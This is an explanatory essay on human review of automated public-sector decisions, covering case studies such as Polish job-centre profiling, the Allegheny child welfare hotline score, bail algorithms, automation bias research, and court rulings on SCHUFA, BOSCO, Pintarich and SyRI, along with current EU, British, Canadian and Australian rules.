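If 10% of outputs are wrong, review reduces the number of errors only if the official is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. If 1% are wrong, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. Review therefore gets harder as the software gets more accurate. This calculation treats all errors as equal, but they rarely are. An official who prevents 40 wrongful benefit cancellations and mistakenly lets 45 people keep their benefit for another month has probably done more good than harm.

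A reviewer can be this selective only if she has time to read the case. She also needs information that has not passed through the software, so that she can check the score against it, as well as the authority to disagree and confidence that doing so won't count against her. Few agencies provide all of this, and Michigan's MiDAS system could issue a fraud finding without any human review.

### Poland's job centres

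In 2014 Polish job centres began using a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the program scored 24 items, eight from the job centre's records and 16 that a counsellor filled in during an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, while those in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, had access to almost none. Jobseekers could not appeal against their profile, so the counsellor was the main safeguard.

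About half of the counsellors changed a computed profile at least once, but together they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. To make a change, a counsellor had to type a justification, and she saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. Accepting the computer's result required no justification and triggered no warning. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the low rate of changes mostly to lack of time, but also to fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

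The figure understates the counsellors' influence, because they also decided how to phrase the questions and which preset answer to tick. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" when she thought a homeless person's main problem was having no address, and "lack of job search skills" when she thought it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors were therefore using discretion at a stage that the log did not record and the jobseeker could not see.

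Poland's state auditors found that the profiling system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. The low rate of changes therefore probably doesn't mean that the profiles were nearly always right. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault. Allegheny County introduced its child welfare score in August 2016. A hotline screener listens to the caller, can look up the family's records, and sees a score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to open an investigation. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the program labels the investigation "mandatory", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

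For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the facts, so the program displayed wrong scores for some families. Doing this deliberately would have been unethical. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores screeners should have seen and compared them with what the screeners did. Its data covered 11,802 referrals, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

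Screeners did best when the displayed score was too low. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since after investigation the county accepted more than half of the underestimated families for services, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 66% of all families with a "mandatory" label. Among families who had the label by mistake, they investigated 57% and overrode the label for the other 43%. Some investigations that followed a mistaken label may still have been justified, because a "wrong" score here means only that it differed from the one the model should have produced. The caller may have described something that warranted a visit regardless of the score.

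De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners did as well as they did. They could still see the correct records. They had learned to screen calls before the score existed, so they knew how to interpret those records themselves. The program also didn't show them a list of the facts behind each score, which they might have trusted instead of checking the original records. The advantage of earlier experience may fade as the county hires people who have never worked without the score.

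In 2022 Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues also found that screeners improved on the same tool's recommendations. They compared four years of decisions with what the county would have done by following the algorithm alone. The algorithm would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%.

### Judges and bail

Judges have more authority to disagree with an algorithm than hotline screeners or job counsellors, and they use it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases. The judge had to choose between cash bail and release on a signature. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that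 the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following the risk scores alone would have given worse results than the judge's own decisions.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The overall effect can hide important differences between defendants. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently detained people the tool had recommended releasing. Studies also found that judges were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

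### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, she follows the machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists have documented both in experts, including pilots who relied on cockpit alerts instead of checking their instruments. Most of this research uses tasks whose answers could be checked at the time. When software makes forecasts, such as which defendants will miss a court date, people often distrust it after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than they are, a tendency called algorithm aversion. An official could plausibly trust a calculated debt too much and a risk score too little.

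Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this and for automation bias, or undue trust in machines, in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it, and varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. In two experiments, with 605 and 904 members of the public, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence against a special trust in machines, but the result would have been the same if people trusted both sources too much.

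The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

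The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker than that for automation bias. The unequal treatment of defendants with the same score fits the theory but does not prove it, because judges also see facts that the score leaves out.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers correct discrimination by the software itself. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had about 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI system and others from one designed to be fair. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the AI was biased, so their review did not filter out the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias in the final decisions, though participants' own biases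 still affected those decisions, so in this experiment fixing the software helped more than having a person check it. The participants worked for private firms, and officials with a legal duty to treat people equally might do better.

A score can also change what the reviewer is trying to achieve. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to act as judges deciding on pretrial release, or as officials deciding on government loans for home improvements. Risk scores made their predictions more accurate but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the bail task, this change increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, it made people more cautious and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Even a reviewer who spotted every wrong score could be affected, because the score draws attention to risk and away from, say, what detention would do to someone's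 job.

Language models give reviewers more text to check and more arguments for accepting a recommendation. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the research, notes that users find it increasingly difficult to tell whether persuasive AI-generated answers are correct. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. All had taken 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases for half of the doctors, who scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial measured what happens when an error reaches the reviewer, though a newer model would make fewer such errors.

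Training may still help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that a sample from the United States Military Academy was less prone to automation bias than the general public. It also warns that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion. People at a military academy differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison cannot show how much training would help staff in a benefits office.

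### Whether oversight excuses bad systems

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Few rested on evidence that people can provide this oversight. Seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

He argues that such rules can also do harm. The promise of a reviewer reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. The agency can also praise the software as more objective than its staff while relying on the same staff to correct it. Austria's employment service presented its jobseeker model as precise and objective, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limitations.

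When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the reviewer. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but he had not chosen to give the police such an unreliable tool.

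Green would keep human reviewers, but he wants agencies to justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned review works, and to obtain public approval. If an agency trusts a system only because someone will frequently overrule it, he thinks the agency should improve the system or stop using it.

The best reply is that Green judges what reviewers can do by the conditions they usually work in, and they could do more in better ones. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish profiling system, criticises earlier research for concentrating on people's cognitive limitations and finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also shape what front-line staff can correct. Polish counsellors had minutes per person and a warning on the screen, while Allegheny's screeners had the original records and experience in using them. Review also makes sense when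 a system is reliable for ordinary cases but poor at rare ones that a person would recognise immediately, such as a jobseeker who missed an appointment because she was in hospital.

This reply refutes the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it does not undermine Green's demand for evidence. Green states the claim less absolutely than his critics might suggest, since he calls the scope for improvement an open empirical question. The screener in Allegheny and the counsellor in Poland share the official title "human reviewer", and an agency can find out which of the two it has only by testing its own arrangements. Poland could have run such a test before launch by having experienced counsellors profile a few hundred people at length and comparing their results with those of the short interviews.

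### Audits, blind decisions, reasons and caseloads

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends training for reviewers, a clear interface and explainable outputs. Explanations are the most doubtful of these, because several experiments that Green cites found that they did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made people trust a wrong recommendation more.

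In a random audit, experts re-examine a sample of finished cases. The sample must include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine, since those contain the errors the reviewer missed. If an agency audits 400 out of 10,000 accepted outputs and finds 20 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The audit helps only those 20 people, and about 480 others remain wrongly treated. It is mainly useful for showing the agency whether its reviewers are catching enough errors.

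Blind second decisions test the reviewer's independence more directly. A second official decides the case without seeing the machine's output, and a third person settles any disagreement. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing an algorithm's suggestion. Blind second decisions in every case would use up most of the time that automation saves, but an agency could require them for a random sample and for the decisions that cause the most harm when wrong. Two officials who rely on the same faulty record will still make the same mistake.

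Requiring reviewers to log their reasons works by making them accountable for their decisions. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly and rely less on automation. Poland's log had the opposite effect because only counsellors who disagreed with the computer had to give reasons. An agency could also require reasons for a random sample of acceptances, though staff in a hurry may paste in the same sentence each time.

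Caseload limits are the most expensive remedy, and the others depend on them. *Computer Says No* also cites evidence that reducing people's mental workload reduces automation bias. At one understaffed Polish job centre, staff processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each. With 20 minutes per person, a counsellor could see about 21 people in a seven-hour day, so the office would need roughly three times as many counsellors to see the same number. An agency that cannot afford the extra staff can let the software approve straightforward applications and reserve its officials' time for refusals and cancellations. Medicare's WISeR trial divides the work in a similar way. Officials would then not see wrong approvals, so the agency would still need to audit a sample of the automatic approvals.

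## Courts, legal responsibility and the right to an explanation

Some of the strongest legal protections apply only to decisions that software makes alone, so it also matters whether an official reviews its output. Before applying these protections, a court may have to determine whether there was a decision at all, and who made it.

### A letter nobody had thought about

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,788, of which about A$335,000 was interest. He asked it to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template, and the software produced a letter in a deputy commissioner's name. The letter accepted a lump sum of A$839,115 and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time, believing he had saved about A$318,000. The tax office later told him the letter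 was a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges in the Federal Court of Australia held that the tax office had made no decision about the interest on Pintarich's tax debt, although it had sent him a letter about it. The official testified that he had not read the letter before it went out and had decided nothing about the interest. The two judges reasoned that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act, and that the letter was an outward act without a conclusion behind it. They agreed with Pintarich about the letter's natural meaning and accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

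Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted that. He would have asked whether the official was doing his normal job and whether the letter looked like a decision to outsiders. Otherwise an agency could disown a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. He also noted that the bank might have lent money it would otherwise have refused. According to Accountants Daily, the official could not customise the template's text or its interest calculation, so the error was not simply his typing mistake. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October.

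The majority's test is awkward for automation because, if nobody thinks about a case, the output may not be a decision unless a statute makes it one. Recipients then can't rely on a favourable letter, and may struggle to show that an unfavourable one reflects a decision they can appeal against. But the majority described the test as a general one that might not suit every legal issue, so the case does not settle the status of fully automated decisions. Kerr's approach is better for citizens because it relies on the letter they received rather than on what an official was thinking, which they can't see.

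### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises with suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly rely on the last exception.

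An organisation could get around this rule by having software produce a score and a person sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

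The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA could deny having decided anything.

The ruling matters to benefit offices as much as to banks, as the Austrian jobseeker case showed. To stay outside Article 22, an agency now has to show what its officials do with a score, so its records of how often they depart from the score become legal evidence. If officials rarely depart from it, that does not prove they are rubber-stamping, because they may have good reasons to follow a good score. But an agency whose staff have five minutes per case and change almost nothing, as in Poland's job centres, would struggle to persuade a court that they decide independently.

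### Who answers for the software

In many countries, statutes give powers to ministers, and officials exercise them. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal held that this is lawful because no minister could make all the decisions personally, and the minister answers to parliament for the officials who do. The reasoning depends on the minister being able to choose suitable people. It does not obviously extend to a computer program, because nobody can question or discipline a program over its decisions.

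Legislatures can pass laws that allow software to make official decisions. Kerr gave the example of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which lets a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. Without such a provision, an agency can still use software to gather facts or draft a decision, but an official with the legal power to decide should then consider the case.

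Courts have so far rejected attempts to shift responsibility to the machine. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal dismissed Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for what it had told a customer (cited in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The judge in the American humanities grants case took a similar view when the government blamed ChatGPT. Albania's Constitutional Court also took a similar view in its remarks on Diella.

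AI agents make responsibility harder to trace. Blycha and colleagues note that technical standards can identify an agent and confirm that it had permission to use a system, but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was legally valid. Suppose a benefits agency's agent requests a claimant's income from a tax office's agent and receives the wrong year's figure. The claimant can appeal against the benefits decision as usual. But if neither agency kept a record of the exchange, she may be unable to prove where the error began, and the two agencies may each blame the other for the cost. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent to a legal person and checking its legal authority every time it acts. That would help with identification, but a register can't establish whether an official was entitled to delegate the power.

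### Spain's order to hand over the code

People who want to challenge a decision need to know how the system reached it. Spain's Supreme Court considered how much they can demand to know when it heard a case about BOSCO, a fixed-rule system that determines who gets a discount on electricity bills. The discount is for people on low incomes and other vulnerable consumers. An electricity company enters the applicant's details into BOSCO. The system checks them against government records and shows the company a green or red flag, usually without giving reasons for a red one.

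Civio, a Spanish watchdog organisation, reported that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and required large families to give consent that the rules did not require. According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount, and the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio also blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals, so the shortfall cannot be attributed to BOSCO's errors alone.

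Civio asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts agreed. On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) overturned their rulings and ordered the government to hand the code over.

The government first objected on copyright grounds. The judges accepted that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO, but copyright mainly protects a creator's income, and the state had written this program to carry out a public duty, not to sell it. They suggested that a confidentiality agreement could deal with any remaining risk.

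The second objection was security. BOSCO connects to sensitive records, including those on disability and domestic violence, and the government's experts warned that attackers could study the code for weaknesses. The judges replied that the experts had described a risk common to all software. If that risk were enough to justify withholding code, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. The code contained no personal data, and independent scrutiny might reveal weaknesses early enough to fix them. Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app despite similar risks.

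The judges also said a description of the program was not enough, because BOSCO is supposed to translate legal rules into instructions, and people can check the translation only by reading those instructions. This argument is strong when a system follows fixed rules. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, for example, someone with the code could have noticed that the program cancelled payments without checking whether cancellation was appropriate. The argument is weaker for a model that learned from data, because its code reveals little without the trained weights and test data.

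Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, sees nothing new in how the court weighed the interests, since Spanish law already requires a narrow reading of the exceptions to public access. The ruling should therefore be easier to use in other cases, but it does not give everyone a right to see the code of every program. The court held that transparency may sometimes require the code, and it relied on BOSCO's effect on poor households and on the lack of reasons for refusals.

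Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025. By August 2026 it was preparing requests for algorithms used in social security and employment services, and recording the arguments that agencies make against disclosure, according to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026).

### Rules for a program and reasons for a person

Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, had reached a related conclusion in April 2019. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. The algorithm sent some teachers far from home to posts they had not asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got better placements, and nobody could explain why.

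The court approved of using software for a large, routine allocation, but held that teachers and judges must be able to understand the rule it applied. This included knowing who had designed the algorithm, how it worked, which priorities it followed and what data it used. In December 2019 the same court added that people must not face a decision made by an algorithm alone, and that the software must not discriminate.

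The Italian judges treated the algorithm's rule as a general administrative rule, even though it was written in code. The Spanish judges refused to classify BOSCO as a regulation and decided the case on freedom of information grounds. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) sides with the Italian view, arguing that software which determines decisions in advance functions as a regulation and should be just as public. If courts accepted this argument, an agency would have to publish its code from the start, and a watchdog would not need seven years of litigation to obtain it.

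People who have been refused something usually need an explanation of their own case rather than the computer code. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled the customer to a clear account of how the credit check had used his or her data to reach its result.

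An explanation may be sufficient if it shows how different data would have changed the result, for example that an applicant would have passed with two more years at the same address. A formula alone is not sufficient, and neither is a detailed description of every step. *La información sobre la lógica aplicada en el credit scoring automatizado* emphasises that a company cannot refuse to explain simply by citing trade secrecy. If it believes the information contains a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

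Such an explanation would have helped many victims of Robodebt, who could have recognised the mistake if the agency had told them it had averaged their income. It would not have revealed the bias against women in Sweden's parental allowance model, because a mother could have learned only which facts had raised her own score, and finding the bias took data on thousands of people. A right to an individual explanation therefore cannot replace an audit.

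### When looking for fraud goes too far

A system can also be unlawful before it makes any decision about anyone. SyRI, or System Risk Indication, let Dutch authorities combine records on work, benefits, tax, housing, debts and other matters to find people at higher risk of fraud. They used it on particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones, without telling residents that it had processed their data. The government kept the risk model secret.

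Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and on 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But an interference with private life has to be proportionate. The court counted the secrecy of the model and its indicators against the government, because the judges could not check whether SyRI was reliable, discriminated or needed so much data.

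The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The ruling did not ban data matching or risk scores, and Dutch authorities continued to use both. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which critics called "Super SyRI", allowing public bodies and some companies to share data in partnerships against crime and fraud.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Such a system needs documentation, logs, checks on its training data and people able to oversee it. A public body must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Authorities with older systems have until August 2030.

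The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, a gap that the delay will not fix. BOSCO probably falls outside the definition, as would a European copy of Robodebt. Article 22 of the GDPR covers such systems because it applies to any automated processing, whether or not the software learned from data. In November 2024, Spain's data protection authority classified BOSCO as an automated decision under that article. A year later, the European Commission proposed rewording the article, mainly to make automated decisions easier in contracts.

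Britain has loosened its version of the rule on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds. Previously they needed one of a few exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so British courts may face the same question as Austrian courts about officials' reliance on scores.

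Canada regulates federal departments' use of automated decision systems through a directive that took effect in 2019. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire about the system's likely effects. The answers produce a score, as a percentage of the maximum, which sets the level of safeguards.

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
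| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably short-term and reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High; difficult to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | A person |

Matching safeguards to the potential harm is sensible, because a mistaken decision about a parking permit does less harm than one about deportation. But the department assesses its own system. If its planned precautions earn at least 80% of the available points, the questionnaire reduces the impact score by 15%. A system that initially scored 55% would fall to level II, where a person doesn't have to make the final decision. Good precautions may justify this reduction, but some of the points depend on untested plans.

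Australia's reform has been slower. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, explanations in plain language and expert scrutiny of the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor such systems. The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require federal agencies and many companies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they automate and the personal information they use. A person with a false debt would still have to find the policy, which need not disclose that the agency had averaged her income.

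### What algorithm registers leave out

Public registers are supposed to let people learn about government algorithms without a lawsuit. The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 and grew as a largely voluntary scheme. An entry typically describes a system's purpose, legal basis, data, supplier, risks and the role people play in decisions. Amsterdam's entry on its welfare model, for instance, explained which employees handled a flagged application and in what order.

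The British register uses a standard form with a short summary for the public and a longer technical section. Government policy, rather than statute, made its use mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no department had added a record since the requirement began, but many records have appeared since that report.

Neither register reliably provides the information an affected person would most want, such as how many people a system flags and how often it is wrong. In the British register's entry on the model for universal credit advances, the agency withholds the number of referrals. Agencies can also leave out details that might help people commit fraud, which removes much of the information about the systems most likely to harm innocent people. Because agencies write their own entries, any mistaken belief they hold about how their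 software works will appear there as fact.

The Spanish judges found a functional description of BOSCO inadequate, and a register entry is usually shorter than such a description. Registers are still useful, because a journalist or lawyer has to know that a system exists before asking for its code or test results. Civio wants Spain to create a mandatory register. Requiring agencies to register a system before using it would deal with missing entries, and requiring a set of error rates in each entry would make the emptiest ones more informative.

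### When delegation can be legitimate

Administrative lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem, in which a legislature gives power to an agency that knows more than the legislature and may have slightly different goals. Caputo draws on the American version of this arrangement to ask when people should let AI systems help govern AI, and much of his argument also applies to ordinary public decisions.

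On this view, the legislature can delegate work it does not fully understand, provided it sets a limited task, gives an "intelligible principle" to guide the delegate, and explicitly authorises any delegation of major questions. Courts then check the process. They can ask whether an agency that limits a chemical considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, even if they do not know whether the limit is scientifically right. The public can comment before a rule takes effect, which also brings in facts that experts have missed. Caputo suggests that AI could do technical work on similar terms, with an accountable person accepting or rejecting the result when the stakes are high.

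This is a better test than asking whether software is accurate or whether a human is involved. An agency could meet it for a tax calculation by pointing to a statute, a published rule and an appeal to an official. The agency would have more trouble meeting it for a finding of fraud, which depends on what a person intended.

The analogy has weaknesses, though. American courts have applied the "intelligible principle" test so generously that the Supreme Court has used it to strike down delegations in only two cases, both in 1935. An agency can work with a vague instruction because its officials hold hearings, argue among themselves and answer to elected politicians. If a legislature gives the same instruction to a software project, a programmer or a model has to make it precise, and nobody may notice that this involves a policy choice.

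Courts also have difficulty establishing the reasons for an AI system's decision. A court can question an official under oath and compare her answers with the files, but a language model's explanation of its own output is poor evidence. Caputo hopes that research into models' internal workings and monitoring of their written reasoning could eventually give people more insight into an AI system than they have into an agency. That is possible, but a court deciding a case today needs evidence that the method works for the particular model the agency used.

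Judicial review is also slow, and it usually starts with someone who has the time and money to complain. American agencies often have to publish a proposed rule and answer comments before it takes effect, but a software update can change thousands of decisions overnight without that notice. To keep the protection Caputo has in mind, an agency would have to treat an update that changes who gets a benefit as a rule change, and publish and test it before switching it on.
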